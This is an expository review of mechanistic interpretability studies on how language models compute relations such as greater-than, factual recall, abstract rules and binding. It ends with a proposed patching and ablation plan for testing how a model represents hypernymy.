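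### Earlier circuits for numbers and facts

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any number above 32 is a sensible continuation, so they scored the model by the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones. The unmodified model scored 81.7%.

Hanna and colleagues replaced the start year with 01 in the contrast prompts. Path patching to the output identified the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one attention head. An MLP can't read other positions, so they looked for heads that supply these MLPs with the start year. The resulting circuit has seven heads, which attend to the start year. The head outputs they examined mostly raise the score of that year. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 apply the relation by raising the scores of later years.

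The model kept 89.5% of its score when everything outside the circuit received the contrast prompt. When the circuit received the contrast prompt and everything else received the original, the score fell to −36.6%. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), for example, uses it to compare the circuits that repeated searches return.

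*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied factual recall in Pythia-2.8B, using prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logit for "Italy", even when the prompt is about something other than the country. Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the logits for many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also raise the logits for many answers of the right type. The correct answer ends up with the highest logit because it receives both the subject-based and the relation-based increases.

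This affects the choice of metric. Suppose the relation heads add 2 to the logit of every country, and the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome". The logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain" is 2 with or without the relation heads. The difference between "Italy" and "Rome" is also 2, but it falls to 0 without the relation heads. Comparing two answers of the same type therefore misses the heads that respond to the relation. Chughtai and colleagues make the same point about the IOI task, where comparing two names leaves out what makes the model predict a name at all.

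Yao, Zhang and colleagues used automated edge search to find circuits for many relations in GPT-2 medium (*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, 2024). One relation, "object superclass", is close to "is a kind of". Its circuit has 102 edges and placed the right answer among the top ten tokens for 52% of test objects, compared with 64% for the full model and none for a random circuit of the same size. The top-ten measure is lenient, because a circuit that raised a few common categories for every object could also do well on it. The antonym circuit scored 40% on test words where the full model scored 0%, so it can't be a faithful copy of what the full model does.

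### Function vectors and prompt format

Some heads seem to represent a task rather than an answer. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to extract a task vector by giving a model examples, such as pairs of opposites, and adding together the average outputs of a few heads. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. The vector has almost no effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later components have to act on it.

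A function vector might represent the relation, the format of the examples, or both. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations, including antonyms and categories (apple, fruit). They wrote each relation as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended examples were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions.

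They also looked for heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation, whatever the format. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 heads on this measure included only one of the 20 with the largest patching effects. They gave the larger Llama-3.1-70B an ambiguous prompt that could be completed with either the opposite of "salty" or its French translation. An antonym function vector taken from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points. A vector from the format-independent heads, taken from the same prompts, raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. When both vectors came from plain English examples, the function vector did slightly better. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), found stable vectors of the format-independent kind for antonyms and categories but not for "previous" and "next".

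### Three types of head for abstract rules

Completing a word relation takes both a rule and stored knowledge. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) removed the need for stored knowledge by using random words. After "fox pen fox" and "sun map sun", the prompt "cup key" should continue with "cup". They call this rule ABA, and the alternative, "fox pen pen", ABB. Llama3-70B got 95% right after two examples.

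One set of prompt pairs is used to find heads that carry the rule. The two prompts in each pair have the same answer but different rules. For example, "cup key" under ABA and "key cup" under ABB both continue with "cup". Patching a head from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to "key" if the head carries the rule, but changes nothing if it carries only the answer. A second set of pairs keeps the rule and swaps the last two words, which finds heads that carry the word itself.

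| Type of head | Layers and position | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early, at the third word of each example | Mark the word by the position of the earlier word it matches |
| Symbolic induction | Middle, at the end of the prompt | Predict which of the two roles comes next |
| Retrieval | Late, at the end of the prompt | Copy the word that has that role |

Yang and colleagues then ablated the heads of each type cumulatively, starting with those that had the largest patching effects, on prompts they had not used for the ranking. For each type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they ablated the lowest-scoring head in the same layer in place of each original head, and the probability fell to zero only after they had ablated almost all the heads.

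This is good evidence that the model needs all three types. But the control exaggerates the contrast, because it uses the lowest-scoring heads, which are the least likely to matter. Random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison. The curves also don't show whether heads of the same type can replace one another, because they aren't compared with a cumulative sum of the heads' separate effects. The order of the three stages is inferred from the heads' layers, positions and attention patterns, because the experiments patched heads and not the paths between them.

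The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors. Across all heads, the symbolic induction and function vector scores had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.13 for ordinary induction heads.

### The same circuit with fewer examples

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, asked whether examples create this circuit or only strengthen it. She studied Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B with up to ten examples. Gemma followed the ABA rule only 17% of the time after one example, but 99% of the time after ten. Mostly the same heads ranked highest throughout, while the effects of patching them grew up to eightfold.

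She then took the heads' outputs from a prompt with ten examples and patched them into prompts with one example or none.

| What she patched into Gemma-2-2B | ABA accuracy, one example | ABA accuracy, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 1% |
| Retrieval heads only | 67% | 18% |
| All the head types that can operate | 88% | 56% |

Without examples there is no third word for the symbol abstraction heads to mark, so the last column covers only 16 heads of the other two types. The retrieval heads alone account for much of the recovery, perhaps because their outputs already contain the answer. The symbolic induction heads provide better evidence of a rule. In Llama, patching them from a prompt with completely different words worked as well as patching them from a matching prompt (83% for both). In Gemma, patching from the prompt with different words had about two-thirds of the effect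 of patching from the matching one, so the signal there is partly specific to the words.

Adding a function vector to Gemma at 25 times its normal strength raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. With the vector still added, ablating the retrieval heads lowered accuracy to 13%, while ablating the symbolic induction heads lowered it only to 65%. This fits a chain in which the vector replaces most of the middle stage and the retrieval heads read the result. However, the answer has to come from the prompt, so removing heads that copy words would probably hurt any version of the task. Wessel points out that the method finds only heads that distinguish the two rules, so it may miss heads that both rules need.

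### Heads shared between relations

A search for the heads behind one relation can find heads that serve many relations. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) placed a true but irrelevant fact before a question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". This makes Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "Tokyo". They used 19 relations, including five of the "is a kind of" type, and searched for the 80 heads whose ablation best reversed the effect.

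On the five taxonomic relations, heads found with a mixture of relations worked slightly better than heads found with only the tested relation, restoring 1.53 times the lost logit difference compared with 1.36 times. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one search on a single relation. These heads cause the model to copy a distracting word, and there is no evidence that they determine what category a sparrow belongs to. A search on hypernymy prompts could easily return them, so it needs other relations as controls. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* also reports heads with several roles, such as reading both a rule and the fact it applies to.

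An attention pattern that matches a relation is weak evidence too. GPT-2 has heads that consistently attend from a verb to its subject. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) found that, by one measure, intervening on these heads affected the model's predictions only marginally more than intervening on random heads, though by another measure it affected them significantly more.

A model may need certain heads for a relation only when it answers in a particular way. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models two pictures with a made-up label and asked which of two new pictures deserved the same label. One repeated the pattern, such as small-large-small, with new objects, and the other reused the old objects but broke the pattern. Zeroing three late heads in Gemma-4-26B reduced its choices to chance when it answered directly.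 When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it chose the repeated pattern every time, even without those heads.

Minegishi and colleagues found the heads by patching between trials where the matching picture was labelled A and trials where it was labelled B. Patching a head that only carried the letter of the chosen picture would have the same effect, so the test doesn't show that these heads recognise the pattern.

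### A relation traced from match to answer

The most complete evidence about paths concerns which object is in which place. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They paired runs that differed in both the picture and the question, so that patching the request, the layout or the chosen location would each produce a different letter.

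Patching 16 heads at the word "star" transferred the chosen location in 85.9% of cases. Patching the queries of eight heads changed which shape the model looked for (81.0%), and patching the keys of eight heads changed the layout it searched (83.1%). The model therefore finds the location by matching queries to keys, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to when it checks the colour of a banana.

Another 16 heads carry the location to the position where the model answers. Gandikota and colleagues let only these relay heads read from the patched run, and the location still transferred in 89.0% of cases. When they kept the patch but gave the relay heads their original input, the original answer returned in 99.8%. These tests show that nearly all of the effect passes through the relay heads. They also show that a location can be both computed by heads and stored, since the model keeps the computed location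 at a token for later use.

### Binding items to roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose a general form for stored relations. Each item, or filler, combines with a role, and the activation is

h = W · vec(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The operation vec arranges the products in a list, and W and b fit that list to the model's activations. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss a case of the same idea, with two matrices, one for each role.

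Suppose that "dog" is (1, 0) and "mammal" is (0, 1), and that the roles "specific term" and "general term" are also (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each sentence then gives four numbers:

| Combination | "A dog is a mammal" | "A mammal is a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog as specific term | 1 | 0 |
| Dog as general term | 0 | 1 |
| Mammal as specific term | 0 | 1 |
| Mammal as general term | 1 | 0 |

Both sentences contain the same words and roles, and only the pairing differs. None of the four numbers represents "is a kind of" on its own. An SAE might learn one feature for each row, in which case ablating "dog as specific term" would not affect a sentence about roses and flowers. Removing the role for every word requires removing one direction for each independent dimension of the fillers. Zhang and McCoy used 128-dimensional fillers in their patching experiments, so one role could occupy up to 128 dimensions.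 Under this account, even a perfectly regular relation would need a joint ablation.

They tested the formula on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It explained more than 60% of the variation in activations in three language models, and more than 90% in three models built to produce sentence embeddings. They also used it to calculate how an activation should change when the subject changes. Patching with the calculated activations gave almost the same results as ordinary patching (correlations above 0.999). But the formula supplied only the difference between two prompts, and the rest of the activation came from the model. They also chose the roles (subject, verb and object) themselves and used only one sentence pattern, so we still don't know whether models store hypernymy this way.

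A relation can also lie in a comparison between two units. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in which two hidden units receive

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The two inputs are the same when H₁ = H₂, and both units are then 0. Zero ablation therefore has no effect on matching pairs, even though the network represents sameness. Patching in values from a pair that differs would reveal this representation, so a test for a relation should use values from another prompt as well as zeros.

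### A proposed test for hypernymy

The plan below is a proposal, not a report of results. It combines the earlier procedures to test how a model represents hypernymy, the relation "is a kind of". The main prompts keep almost the same words and change what the model has to supply:

- "A dog is a kind of" (a more general word, such as "mammal")
- "One kind of dog is a" (a more specific word, such as "poodle")

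For each prompt, let D be the logit for "mammal" minus the logit for "poodle". The outcome is

R = D(first prompt) − D(second prompt)

If D is 4 on the first prompt and −2 on the second, R is 6. A model that doesn't distinguish the two relations gives the same D for both prompts, so R is 0 even if the model always ranks "mammal" higher. Comparing a general word with a specific one also keeps relation heads visible, whereas comparing "mammal" with "flower" would not.

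The obvious answer, "animal", is unsuitable because it can't follow "a" in the second prompt, so grammar alone would lower its score. The prompts also differ in word order, so activations at "dog" can depend on the relation only in the second prompt, where "kind" comes first. Another pair, "A dog is one kind of" and "A dog of one kind is a", keeps both words in the same positions. Its second prompt is awkward, so the experimenter should use the pair only if the model answers both prompts correctly.

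Llama-3.1-8B would be a convenient first model because it has public SAEs. The test should split the words into three groups: one for ranking features and heads, one for choosing how many to ablate, and one for the reported results. Gandikota and colleagues split their prompts this way.

1. **Find the place.** Patch the whole residual stream from one prompt into the other at "dog", "kind" and the last token, one layer at a time. Continue only where this changes D.
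2. **Ablate single features.** As candidates, take features whose strength differs between the two prompts for most words in the first group, which excludes features for particular animals. Ablate each one with zero and with its value from the other prompt, and compare the fall in R with that from matched controls.
3. **Ablate features jointly.** Rank the candidates with gradients averaged over several points, since single effects would miss substitutes. Ablate the top k for increasing k and compare the curve with the running total of separate effects.
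4. **Search for backups.** Ablate the strongest candidate and measure how much the effects of the others grow. If no candidate has an effect on its own, try each one in turn as the starting point. Repeat the search with attention heads.
5. **Patch paths through attention.** Change what the heads at the last token read from "dog" and from "kind", with separate tests for keys and values. Change the queries at the last token separately. Then repeat the tests with the candidate features held at their original strengths.
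6. **Patch paths through MLPs.** Repeat step 5 with the MLPs at the last token frozen. Whatever part of the effect disappears must have passed through them.

To hold the features fixed in step 5, the experimenter uses

h′ = h₂ + Σᵢ (fᵢ(1) − fᵢ(2)) dᵢ

Here h₂ is the activation from the second prompt, and fᵢ(1) and fᵢ(2) are a candidate feature's strengths on the two prompts. The heads receive everything from the second prompt except the candidate features. If R still falls, something other than those features carries the relation.

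### Predictions under four hypotheses

The numbers in the table are illustrative, not measured. R starts at 6.0, and the test covers 20 candidate features. Under the first hypothesis, one feature contributes all 6.0. Under the second, each of the 20 contributes 0.3. Under the third, three features each have a strength of 0.8, and R = 4 · min(sum, 1.5), where sum is the total of their strengths. Under the fourth, heads compute the relation directly from the words and their order.

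| Fall in R | One compact feature | Many additive features | Parallel substitutes | Heads, no stored feature | Pair it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single ablation | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | Compact and additive |
| Sum of 20 single ablations | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0.4 | Additive and substitutes |
| Joint ablation of all 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 | Substitutes and heads |
| Growth in another feature's effect after the first ablation | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | Additive and substitutes |
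| Attention paths patched, features held fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | Substitutes and heads |
| Part of that fall that passes through MLPs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Heads and MLPs |

The last row tests whether the heads apply the relation in the fourth hypothesis. It doesn't help distinguish between any of the four hypotheses. A value of 4.0 instead of 0.5 would suggest that the heads fetch "dog" and the MLPs apply the relation, as in the greater-than circuit.

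The backup search repeats a comparison from the joint ablation, but it can find a substitute that the ranking missed. Suppose the candidate list contains only two of the three substitutes. Ablating both lowers R by 2.8, to 3.2, which could look as if the relation depends partly on heads. Searching all the active features with those two ablated should reveal the third.

Real results will probably fall between the columns. Features in successive layers can relay the same signal, so steps 2 to 4 should cover one layer at a time before combining layers.

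The pattern in the fourth column could also arise because the model stores the relation in a form the SAE didn't capture. Patching only the SAE's error from one prompt into the other would test this. If R falls, some of the signal lies outside the features, and a second SAE or a direct search for a small subspace might find it. The filler-role account also predicts small effects from features shared by many words, because the relation would be spread over a separate feature for each word and role. Removing the whole subspace for a role would test that account.

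### What the plan cannot settle

The model may have memorised that dogs are mammals and poodles are dogs without using any general relation. Testing on other real words helps only if the model hasn't memorised those pairs too, but invented words avoid the problem. A prompt could state "Every blick is a dorf. Every dorf is a wug." and continue with "A dorf is a kind of" or "One kind of dorf is a". The right answers are "wug" and "blick". Each appears only once in the stated facts, so the model can't choose between them by copying the word that hasn't been repeated. A model that continued the earlier phrase "dorf is a" would get the second prompt wrong. But these prompts test reasoning from stated facts, which may use different heads from recalling what a dog is, so the results can't establish how the model handles real words.

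The main prompts also can't change the relation alone, because changing it alters the word order and the kind of word that comes next. A feature that means "a general category comes next" could pass every step without representing how dogs relate to mammals. Repeating the tests with questions such as "Is every dog a mammal?" would help, because the answer is "yes" or "no" rather than a category. If the same features and heads mattered there, a shared representation of the relation would be more likely. If they didn't, the model might have a separate mechanism for each format, or the features and heads found with the main prompts might only prepare the model to name a category. Opiełka and colleagues give reason to expect some difference between formats.

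Finally, a dog is also an animal, a pet and a canine, and there are hundreds of breeds. An ablation that moves probability from "mammal" to "pet" lowers R, although "pet" is still a reasonable answer. One remedy is to add up probabilities over lists of words, as in the greater-than study. The score is then the log of the total for general words minus the log of the total for breeds. This score depends on the lists, so the experimenter should report how much of the model's probability they cover before and after each ablation. If that share falls sharply, the experimenter can't tell from the score whether the model has lost the relation or switched to answers that aren't on either list.
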